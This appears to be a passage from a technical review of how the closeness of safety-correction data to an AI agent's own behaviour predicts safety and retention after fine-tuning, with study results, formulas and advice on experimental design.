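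Li and colleagues also conclude that reducing drift does not reliably preserve other abilities, but their results support drift as a predictor more than this conclusion suggests. In the table, the three objectives with a drift below 0.01 preserved the other scores almost completely, and the two with a drift above 0.04 lost 8 to 9 percentage points. The penalty nearly halved the drift without better preserving the other scores, but the drift was still five times as high as under PG-SFT. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average on the other benchmarks was 64.6% before training, 52.2% after plain fine-tuning (drift 0.245), 60.4% with the penalty (drift 0.111) and 63.5% after proximal fine-tuning (drift 0.0014). The penalty's benefit disappears in their overall average because that average includes the coding-agent tasks, where the penalty cut the number solved from 31 to 16.

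Drift tracked retention fairly well in these two models, but Nie's small experiment, which used a cruder measure, found very different retention at nearly equal drift. Neither study can establish that drift causes the loss, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own.

The comparison also shows that a distance between data and agent can predict results only for a given way of training. Within each model, every objective used the same recorded runs, so the data's likelihood, coverage and importance weights did not change. Yet the number of tasks solved by Qwen3-4B-Thinking ranged from 12 to 31 across objectives.

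### Which improbable turns to learn from

PG-SFT itself depends on a likelihood measure that a developer can compute before training. It addresses a familiar problem, that a turn may be improbable because of its decision or because of its style. The base model scores each recorded turn twice, once with the ordinary history and once with a hint that reveals the turn's action. If $b_t$ is the probability of token $t$ without the hint and $b_t^{+}$ its probability with the hint, the turn's coefficient is

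$$g=\frac{\sum_t \max(b_t^{+}-b_t,\,0)}{\sum_t (1-b_t)}$$

The coefficient is the rise in token probabilities that the hint produces, divided by the total possible rise. It is high when the turn becomes predictable once the model is given the decision, and low when much of the turn remains hard to predict, perhaps because of the writer's style. The training target then raises each recorded token's probability from $b_t$ to $b_t+g(1-b_t)$. In the data for Qwen3.5-4B, the median coefficient was 0.24, and a tenth of the turns had coefficients above 0.61.

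The control in the table tests whether this selection matters. It had about the same drift as PG-SFT but solved 50 tasks, compared with 59 for PG-SFT, which suggests that it matters where a model departs from its old behaviour. However, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors and comes from one training run of each kind. The control did better on short programming problems, solving 72 out of 120, compared with 61 for PG-SFT.

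The coefficient averages over the turn, so for a safety correction it has the same weakness as perplexity. Suppose the hint raises the probability of the first token in the 40-token question to the file owner from 0.02 to 0.9, and leaves the other 39 tokens at 0.78 each. The hint explains almost all of the decision to ask, but $g$ is only $0.88/9.56$, or 0.09, because the other 39 tokens make up most of the denominator. The target for the first token would then be 0.11, so perfect training would teach the agent to ask in about one run out of nine.

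Li and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its probability under the model, as *Mind the Gap* did successfully in mathematics. A coding agent trained this way solved 40 tasks, 14 fewer than before training. They attribute the drop to the weighting suppressing improbable tokens, which in agent data include important decisions as well as stylistic preferences.

### Likelihood and safe answers

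Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, report safety and retention separately, along with the perplexity of safety data before training. They studied models that write out long reasoning before answering. To produce safety data, they added an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. After using a second model, Llama-Guard-3, to discard unsafe answers, they trained the original model on its accepted answers without the instruction, so that training used the same kind of prompt as deployment. FATE, by contrast, keeps its repair prompt during training.

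Their theory separates the distance that safety requires from the distance that it does not. Let $A$ be the share of the model's own answers to a request that the checker accepts, $p$ the distribution of all its answers, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of its accepted answers. For any source $r$ that produces only accepted answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log A+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

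If the agent in the folder example acts safely 2% of the time, every source of safe actions diverges from it by at least 3.91 nats. The last term is the excess, which comes from choosing differently among safe actions or wording them differently. Sampling from the agent until it acts safely adds no excess but would take about 50 attempts per record.

The refusal instruction makes safe answers more frequent, but it may also change which safe answers the model gives. Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting excess is at most $\log(1+V)$. To compute $V$, take the ratio of each answer's probability with the instruction to its probability without it, over the model's own accepted answers, and divide the variance of this ratio by its squared mean. When the ratios are used as importance weights, the effective fraction of the sample is $1/(1+V)$, so the bound links importance weights to likelihood.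 If the effective fraction is one half, the excess is at most 0.69 nats per answer.

The experiments used perplexity as the diagnostic. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model's own safety data had a perplexity of 1.55, and STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger teacher, had 7.35. Some of this gap probably comes from sampling, because the model's own answers were generated at a temperature of 0.6 with unlikely tokens excluded, which lowers perplexity whatever the content.

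The table compares results on two of the seven main models. The failure rate averages the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of needless refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. The reasoning score is the average across four mathematics and science benchmarks. SafeChain contains 40,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The self-written data use SafeChain's prompts.

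| Safety data | Qwen3-1.7B: failures | Qwen3-1.7B: reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: failures | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 64.9% | 39.1% | 67.7% |
| SafeChain | 37.6% | 60.9% | 33.7% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 25.6% | 65.0% | 13.6% | 64.5% |
| Written by the model itself | 17.4% | 64.4% | 19.1% | 67.6% |

Training on the model's own data gave the lowest failure rate in six of the seven models, which fits the idea that data closer to a model's own behaviour improve safety more. But perplexity did not predict how well reasoning was retained in the case where both figures are known. STAR-1 was far less probable under Qwen3-1.7B than the self-written data, yet the model's reasoning was slightly better after training on STAR-1. The other model in the table was safest after training on STAR-1, but its reasoning score fell by about three points.

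The datasets in these comparisons differ in more than who wrote them. STAR-1 is much smaller than the self-written data and covers different requests. SafeChain uses the same prompts as the self-written data but not the instruction to refuse, so better results with self-written data could come from that instruction or from the model having written the data itself.

Two further experiments distinguish between these explanations. In one, the models wrote their own data without the instruction. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept only prompts for which all five were safe. Such answers are about as close to the model's own behaviour as training data can be, but Qwen3-8B's failure rate was 19.6% before training and 21.3% afterwards, compared with 4.5% with the instruction.

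Part of the reason may be that the data cover few of the model's failures. If a model answers a request safely half the time, the chance that five answers are all safe is $0.5^5$, or 3%. If it does so nine times out of ten, the chance is 59%. The procedure therefore drops most of the requests on which the model needs correcting. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that a model learns nothing from repeating its existing answers.

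In the other experiment, two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, each wrote safety data with the instruction and then trained on the other's data. The DeepSeek model's failure rate fell by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points (from 50.2% to 42.2%) when it trained on its own data. The swap lowered both models' reasoning scores, Qwen3-1.7B's by 22.6 points. A pair of larger models showed the same pattern. The DeepSeek model in that pair had a reported safety gain of 25.3%, presumably in percentage points, after the swap, compared with 14.3 points from its own data.

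Training on another model's text harmed retention but, for the DeepSeek models, improved safety more than training on their own text did. The most likely reason is that the Qwen models were already safer and wrote better refusals. The checker rejected 3.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful requests and 12.9% of the small DeepSeek model's. A developer who chose between the two training sets by likelihood alone would have protected the DeepSeek model's reasoning but given up some of the safety improvement.

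Editing a model's own text can do similar damage. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from self-written refusals and left the other training answers intact, the safety failure rate of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%. The reasoning score of Qwen3-4B fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The smallest Qwen model was an exception, as its safety failure rate fell slightly.

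### Training on the model's current answers

If closeness decided the result, methods that train on the current model's own fresh answers should do best. Lee and colleagues tested two such methods on Qwen3-0.6B. In reinforcement learning, a safety checker scored the model's answers. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model given the refusal instruction supplied the target probabilities for every token.

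| Training | Failures | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% |
| Fixed self-written data | 29.7% | 44.0% |
| Fixed self-written data, with a penalty for drift on harmless requests | 26.4% | 45.5% |

Both methods with fresh answers start from the same kind of text and preserved reasoning, but their failure rates differ by 8 points. Evidently, both who wrote an answer and what the model learns about it matter. The reasoning result agrees with *RL's Razor* (2025) by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lee and colleagues cite for the finding that online reinforcement learning preserves earlier knowledge better than fine-tuning. Here the advantage is less than two points, in one small model, and the penalty for drift removes nearly all of it.

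The safety scores in these experiments also depend on Llama-Guard-3, which both filtered the training data and judged most of the final answers. Filtering with WildGuard instead changed the results very little, with Qwen3-4B's failure rate moving from 5.1% to 4.9%. The models therefore probably did not just learn to satisfy one filter, though most of the score still came from Llama-Guard-3's judgments.

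All the models answered single requests without tools, so they had no earlier actions that could affect their answers. The experiments can therefore test action mismatch but not the history mismatch that builds up over an agent's run.

### Safe records and unsafe policies

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) studied 15 simulated robot tasks in which a policy has to move quickly or reach a target while keeping its accumulated safety cost within a budget. They trained a scoring model to judge which of two short clips is safer, used its average score to select whole recorded runs, and trained a policy to imitate those runs. With 200 labelled runs, a statistical test has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe.

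The share of unsafe runs in the data broadly predicted how safe the trained policy was. Imitating all the recorded runs kept the average cost within budget on 2 of the 15 tasks, while imitating only the runs that were truly within budget did so on 12. The complete selection procedure also succeeded on 12, although its test approved the selection on only 4 tasks.

But training on mostly or entirely safe runs did not guarantee a safe policy. On the navigation task PointButton2, the policy trained only on safe runs had an average cost of 32.9 (margin of error 2.6), above the limit of 25. On Swimmer, a policy trained on a selection with 14.5% unsafe runs had an average cost of 58.9, above the limit of 20. The Swimmer result is less certain because its margin of error over five training runs was 62. A policy trained on a larger selection for the same task stayed within the limit, so a shortage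 of data may have contributed to the high cost.

Haroon and Fleming also checked whether the quality of the scoring model predicted how safe the policy would be. They used nine tasks and a different training method, which weights individual steps by their estimated safety. Neither accuracy on held-out comparisons nor agreement between independently trained scoring models about single steps predicted the policy's safety. The policy failed on some of the tasks with the best agreement.

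Replacing the scoring model with the exact cost of each step, or of the steps to come, did not improve any result, and costs reached 235 and 169 on two tasks with a budget of 20. The proposed explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes several coordinated steps, and weighting steps individually can disrupt that coordination.

They also construct an example in which a per-step figure is misleading. Suppose one fifth of the recorded runs are safe throughout, and in the others each step is safe with probability 0.7. Then 76% of all steps are safe. A policy that sees only the current step number can do no better than copy this average, so it stays safe over 20 steps with probability $0.76^{20}$, or 0.4%. Selecting the entirely safe runs before training solves the problem. A language-model agent can do better than such a policy because its history shows whether it has acted safely so far. If it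 copied the recorded runs perfectly, it would stay safe throughout about 20% of its own runs, so the 76% would still be a poor forecast of how often it completes a run safely.

As with the coding agents, the training method mattered as well as the data. Haroon and Fleming gave the approved selections for four tasks to another learner, which aims for a requested level of reward and cost, and all 36 of its policies stayed within budget. When they then allowed up to 40% unsafe runs in a selection, simple imitation stayed within budget in 22 of 24 cases, but the other learner exceeded it on at least one selection for every navigation task. They attribute this to imitation averaging over the data, while the other learner favours the high-reward runs, which are often unsafe.

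### Comparing the predictors

There is even less evidence that coverage, importance weights or the gap between the two safety scores predicts behaviour after training. Lauffer and colleagues did not test whether coverage predicted the benefit of their takeover data. The early warnings from effective sample size came from reinforcement learning. *GUI-Libra* compared offline and live scores for task success, not safety.

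None of these studies relates coverage or effective sample size to whether a language-model agent acts safely, and none compares all four measures on the same corrected safety trajectories. FATE measures safety in an agent's own runs, which is the relevant outcome, but Yin and colleagues did not report how probable the repairs were in deployment. The table therefore combines evidence from different kinds of model and task.

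| Measure | Outcome | Strength of evidence | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the data, before training | Skill on the trained task | Moderate: a large correlational study and a selection experiment on four models | Length and content of the texts |
| Likelihood of the data, before training | Retention | Weak and conflicting | Which tokens are improbable, especially in the reasoning |
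| Likelihood of the data, before training | Safe answers to single requests | Weak: one study of seven main models, with a data swap that points the other way | Quality of the refusals and size of the data sets |
| Drift from the base model, after training | Retention | Moderate in two small models, with a conflicting result in a third | Training objective |
| Coverage of the agent's histories | Skill of coding agents | Weak and indirect | Differences in run length and in the loss |
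| Effective sample size | Collapse of reinforcement learning | Moderate for that purpose; none for fine-tuning on edits | Use of importance weights in the training itself |
| Score on supplied histories, after training | Live task success | Weak: few checkpoints, some from the same training run | Different tasks in the two tests |
| Share of unsafe runs in the data, before training | Safety of simulated robots | Moderate: 15 tasks, with clear exceptions | Amount of data and choice of learner |

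## Testing the measures on one's own agent and acting on the result

A developer who wants to rely on one of the four measures has to test it on their own agent. They can do this in a small experiment by training copies of the agent on data sets that teach the same safe decision but differ in wording and history.

### Varying wording and history separately

Suppose the developer chooses 400 tasks in which the right decision is to ask a file's owner before deleting anything. The agent and another model each work on every task up to that decision, which gives two histories per task. For each history, the developer gets two versions of the question to the owner, one in the agent's wording and one in the other model's. This gives four data sets of 400 records each. The developer can then compare the wordings to see the effect of action mismatch, and the histories to see the effect of history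 mismatch.

The decision is always the same, so the wording comparison measures only the action mismatch that comes from style. The agent may still be more likely to ask after one history than after another, so the developer should also record the edit point's score in each data set.

Each record ends with the question, and the loss is computed only on the question. If the loss included earlier turns, the agent would also learn the other model's style from the data sets that contain that model's histories. The developer also has to convert that model's tool calls to the agent's format, as Lauffer and colleagues do before training on their expert's trajectories. To get the agent's own wording, the developer should sample continuations of a history until the agent asks without a hint, since text written with a hint can still score as foreign.

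Before training, the developer measures all four data sets. The other model's wording should lower the likelihood of the rest of the action, and the other model's histories should lower coverage of the agent's failures. If they don't, the data sets are too similar to test anything.

Any other difference between the data sets could distort the comparison:

- **Quality.** The other model may ask a better question, for example by listing the files. Both versions should contain the same facts and pass the same safety check.
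- **Length.** A question of 80 tokens gives the agent twice as many tokens to learn from as one of 40.
- **Number of examples.** If a check rejects one version of a record, the developer should drop that task from all four data sets.
- **Difficulty.** Using the same tasks is not quite enough, because one model's histories may show the owner's name in the latest listing and the other's only in an early one. The developer should match the histories on such features.

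A comparison in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of wording alone, though in mathematics. A small student model continued its own failed solutions using a critique, then trained on the continuations. When the teacher model wrote the continuations from the same points with the same critique, average accuracy after training was 0.66 percentage points lower. But each version had only one training run, and the standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.5 points, so two runs of the same version could easily differ by that much.

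### How many runs the test needs

With three seeds per data set, the experiment takes 12 training runs. Each trained agent then works alone on 400 held-out tasks, and the developer records how many attempts are unsafe and how many tasks the agent completes. The table shows invented unsafe rates, averaged over seeds.

| | Agent's wording | Other model's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's histories | 10% | 14% |
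| Other model's histories | 22% | 30% |

The other model's histories raise the unsafe rate by 14 points on average (from 12% to 26%), and its wording raises it by 6 (from 16% to 22%). Wording also seems to matter more with the other model's histories, where it adds 8 points, than with the agent's own, where it adds 4.

Whether these differences are real depends on two sources of error. An unsafe rate of 20% over 400 independent rollouts has a standard error of

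$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{400}}=2\text{ points}$$

so the 95% margin is about 4 points either way. The rollouts have to be independent. If they consist of 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only about 108 independent rollouts, and the margin grows to 7.5 points.

The seed adds further variation. Suppose that training again with another seed changes the true unsafe rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. Together with the sampling error, this gives the measured rate of one run a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Each average effect compares six runs with six others, so its margin is about 4.8 points. The 14-point effect of the histories is well above this margin, and the 6-point effect of wording is just above it. The difference between the 8-point and 4-point effects of wording has a margin of 9.6 points, so the experiment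 cannot show whether wording matters more with foreign histories. More seeds would help more than more rollouts, since even an unlimited number of rollouts would only reduce the 4.8-point margin to 4.0.

This design can show that wording or history matters, but not that a measure predicts transfer. The three runs on each data set share the same likelihood, coverage and effective sample size before training, so the 12 runs provide only four values of each measure. Four data sets can be ranked in 24 ways, and a measure unrelated to transfer would match their order of transfer, or its exact reverse, in 2 of the 24 (8%) by chance. Even a perfect ranking would therefore not be significant at the 5% level.

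Treating the 12 runs as independent would hide this problem. With 12 independent points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at 5%. If runs on the same data set give similar results, a useless measure would exceed that threshold in at least 8 of the 24 orders, or a third of them.

A developer testing a predictor with 12 runs does better to train once on each of 12 different data sets, for example by combining four sources of wording with three proportions of the agent's own histories. Even with 12 data sets, an observed correlation of 0.6 could reflect a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.9. Testing three unrelated measures also gives a 14% chance that at least one looks significant by luck. The developer should therefore choose the exact version of each measure in advance and confirm a promising one on new data sets.

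### What to do about each pattern

The readings suggest different repairs, even before the developer knows which measure predicts best.

| Readings | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores on connecting words or formatting; the agent's failures are covered | Foreign style | Reword the corrections without changing the decisions, then repeat the safety check |
| Familiar wording; many failures are uncovered | Missing situations | Collect corrections at histories from the agent's own failures |
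| Foreign style and uncovered failures | Both | Collect the histories first, because the new corrections will need their own wording |
| The cumulative log-weight keeps moving after the correction | Another model wrote the continuation | Let the agent continue in the real environment, or end the record at the correction |
| The agent already gives the corrected decision a high probability | Little to learn | Look for histories where the agent fails |
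| Good readings, but a poor free-running score | A fault outside the data, or one the measures miss | Check the judge, the prompts and the training run |

A low score at the edit point alone requires no repair.

When the readings are good but the agent acts unsafely on its own, the easiest first step is to check the judge by having people reread a sample of the runs it flagged as unsafe. Next, the developer should compare the exact prompts used in training and deployment, since a leftover hint or a different chat template can keep the agent from using what it learned. The teacher-forced score, which shows how the agent does on supplied histories, then helps narrow down the cause. If the agent does badly there too, it probably never learned the corrections, and the fault may lie in the learning rate or in which tokens counted in the loss. If it does well, restarting it on its own histories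 shows whether unfamiliar situations are the problem despite the good readings.

A few bad records can also harm a training run without changing the average distance much. In the data for their larger agent, Lauffer and colleagues found 45 trajectories (3.6%) in which the agent repeated the same action or kept reading files. All 45 had passed the software tests. Leaving them in reduced the improvement from the takeover data by about two fifths.

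### Training a model to reword corrections

When corrections are written in a style foreign to the agent, the simplest fix is to have the agent rewrite each one in its own words, as in *Mind the Gap* and Hinted Decoding. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out that these rewrites may have high probability only when the agent is given the rewriting prompt, so they train a separate rewriting model by reinforcement learning.

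The rewriting model is a copy of the original model with a small set of extra trainable weights. For each mathematics problem, it writes ten versions of the expert's solution. Each version receives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1+\lambda_{\text{dist}}\,r_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\,r_{\text{div}}\big)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and a language model judges the reasoning to be sound, and 0 otherwise. The likelihood reward $r_{\text{dist}}$ is higher for versions with a higher average log-probability per token when the original model sees only the question. The diversity reward $r_{\text{div}}$ favours versions that differ in meaning from the other correct ones. Because $r_{\text{task}}$ multiplies everything, a wrong solution earns nothing, however natural it sounds.

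After this training, the rewriting model produces one version of each solution in a new set of 50,000. If a version fails the check, the expert's original stays in the data. The table shows average accuracy after fine-tuning on the resulting data. The general benchmarks exclude mathematics.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B: general | Mistral-7B: mathematics | Mistral-7B: general |
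|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 45.2% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| Expert solutions | 21.8% | 37.3% | 15.4% | 32.8% |
| Rewriting as in *Mind the Gap* | 20.3% | 40.4% | 14.6% | 34.4% |
| Trained rewriting model | 21.1% | 43.2% | 16.5% | 37.6% |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 36.3% |

The trained rewriting model preserved most of the general abilities that ordinary fine-tuning damaged, and kept most or all of the gain in mathematics. Removing the likelihood reward lowered the Llama model's general score from 43.2% to 39.4%, but hardly changed the share of rewrites that passed the check. The diversity reward added 0.9 points in mathematics and 2.2 on the general benchmarks.

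Training the rewriting model takes most of the GPU time. For the Llama model, this took 38.2 GPU-hours, followed by 1.5 for rewriting and 5.8 for fine-tuning, compared with 5.5 in total for fine-tuning on the original solutions. A developer can reuse the rewriting model on several data sets, because one trained on mathematics worked almost as well on logic and medical questions as one trained on those subjects. But Wang and colleagues tested this reuse only with the same underlying model. A developer who corrects an agent over several rounds changes the model each time and may have to train the rewriter again.

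For safety corrections, $r_{\text{task}}$ would have to check that the rewritten action is still safe, and the likelihood would have to be computed under the deployment prompt. A strict check matters because accuracy in mathematics fell from 21.1% to 19.5% when Wang and colleagues rewarded likelihood and diversity even in wrong solutions. They acknowledge that they did not compare the language model's judgments of reasoning with human ones, and they tested skill and retention but not safety. Rewording also cannot supply missing histories.

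### Corrections at the agent's own histories

If the training data use wording familiar to the agent but leave out many of its failures, the developer needs corrections that start from the agent's own histories. Someone then has to supply a safe action for a situation the agent created, and such situations may be unfamiliar to a teacher model.

The study of critiques measured how serious this is by having a 4-billion-parameter teacher continue a 1.7-billion-parameter student's solutions from eight points between the beginning and seven eighths of the way through. On failed solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82% at the beginning to 29% at the last point, where half of its wrong continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. On the student's correct solutions, the teacher's accuracy never fell below 93%, so length alone doesn't explain the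 decline. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that a 32-billion-parameter teacher became less accurate and less confident as the student's text got longer, but stayed much more confident on its own text.

A developer can test for the same weakness before collecting corrections. The teacher continues a sample of the agent's histories, and a judge counts how often the teacher's next action is safe. If the teacher is safe in 98% of its own runs but on only 70% of the agent's histories, about 30% of its corrections will need replacing. *ADWIN* (2026) describes a warning sign that doesn't require judging, the share of student texts in which every token so far is among the teacher's top $k$ choices.

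*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids unreliable advice by training on only the early part of failed solutions. That would be a poor choice for the folder agent because its dangerous decisions come late. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher first, rewarding it for reaching correct answers from the student's unfinished solutions. This requires another round of reinforcement learning.

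**Stitching a correction to the agent's mistake.** Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, keep the student's mistake in the record but don't show it to the teacher. As the student writes a solution, the teacher scores each step by its average probability per token:

$$V=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_T(y_i\mid c_i)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, $y_i$ is the step's $i$-th token and $c_i$ is everything before it. The student has strayed if $V$ falls below a threshold. This threshold is lower where the teacher's next-token entropy is high and several continuations are reasonable. The method then goes back to the step where $V$ dropped most sharply, provided the step before it was above its threshold. The teacher writes a new continuation from just before the drop. The training record consists of the student's text up to the point where it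 strayed, the word "However", and the teacher's continuation.

With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, this method averaged 66.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% for fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions and 59.4% for the best alternative. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.8% when the teacher had to continue from the flawed text, and to 83.6% when the flawed text was left out of the record. Each difference is about one standard error if the results are independent, but two other benchmarks showed the same pattern. In a separate comparison with smaller models, on-policy distillation did almost as well even though the teacher scores the student's flawed text directly, so the teacher's confusion does not always ruin training.

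Generating 1,000 records took three to four hours on eight GPUs. The method also requires a teacher whose log-probabilities are available, which rules out many commercial models.

A stitched record has its own history mismatch, because the teacher wrote the continuation for a history without the mistake. A student solving a mathematics problem can disregard its earlier steps, but an agent's actions have consequences. If the agent has already deleted the files, a continuation that asks their owner about them makes no sense. The method therefore suits mistakes that the agent makes in its reasoning, before it acts. For example, the agent might write that the files look unused, and the correction would continue with "However, the listing shows that they belong to someone else". The loss should exclude the agent's mistake, because training would otherwise reinforce it.

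**Letting the agent write the correction after a critique.** The study of critiques offers another way to use a weak teacher. Even where the teacher rarely reached the right answer, about three quarters of the errors it pointed out were real. In the study's method, CriticOPD, the teacher receives the right answer and lists the student's errors. The student then rewrites its solution from the last error onwards with this critique in its context. During training, the teacher sees the critique when it scores the rewrite, but the student does not. Average accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. For safety corrections, this method would combine the agent's own histories with its own wording, though as with any hint, the developer has to score the result under the deployment prompt.

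Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that corrections collected at the agent's own histories also go out of date as training changes the agent. In *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), 99% of the text beginnings sampled from a student had become less likely after 40 training steps. This is weaker evidence of change than it sounds, because text sampled from one policy is on average less probable under any other, even if both reach much the same situations. Coverage measured on new rollouts is a better guide to when the developer should collect corrections again.

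### When a measure becomes the target

When a developer chooses or rewrites data to improve a score, the score can improve while the data get worse. The easiest way to raise the likelihood score is to delete every unlikely correction. Suppose the correction in each of 400 records is to ask the owner, which the agent would do 2% of the time in 300 of them and 60% of the time in the other 100. The average surprisal at the edit point is 3.06 nats. Deleting the 300 records lowers it to 0.51 nats, but it also removes the corrected examples for every situation in which the agent nearly always fails to ask.

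Wang and colleagues tried a milder form of deletion, dropping the quarter of the examples whose rewrites had failed the check. The Llama model's accuracy in mathematics was 20.3%, compared with 21.1% when the expert's originals stayed in. This result is doubtful because the five benchmark scores behind the 20.3% are almost identical to those they report for *Mind the Gap*, which suggests a copying error.

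Rewriting can also lower the average loss without making the decision itself any more likely. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the loss per token falls from 0.74 for the original solution to 0.44 for the trained model's version. They attribute the drop to concise text in the model's preferred format, but the new version is longer than the original and begins by repeating the question. Predictable filler lowers a per-token average. If the 40-token question to the file owner averages 0.34 nats, adding 100 tokens of polite padding at 0.05 nats each lowers the average to 0.13, but the token that begins the question still has a probability of 0.02.

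A correlation found in the 12 test runs may also stop holding once the developer optimises the measure, because none of those data sets contained padding or had lost its hardest corrections. Keeping one measure out of the optimisation helps detect these problems. If the developer uses likelihood to guide the rewording, a fall in the coverage of failures will reveal deleted corrections, and the score at the edit point will reveal padding. The final comparison should use free runs on tasks that the developer did not use to choose the data.
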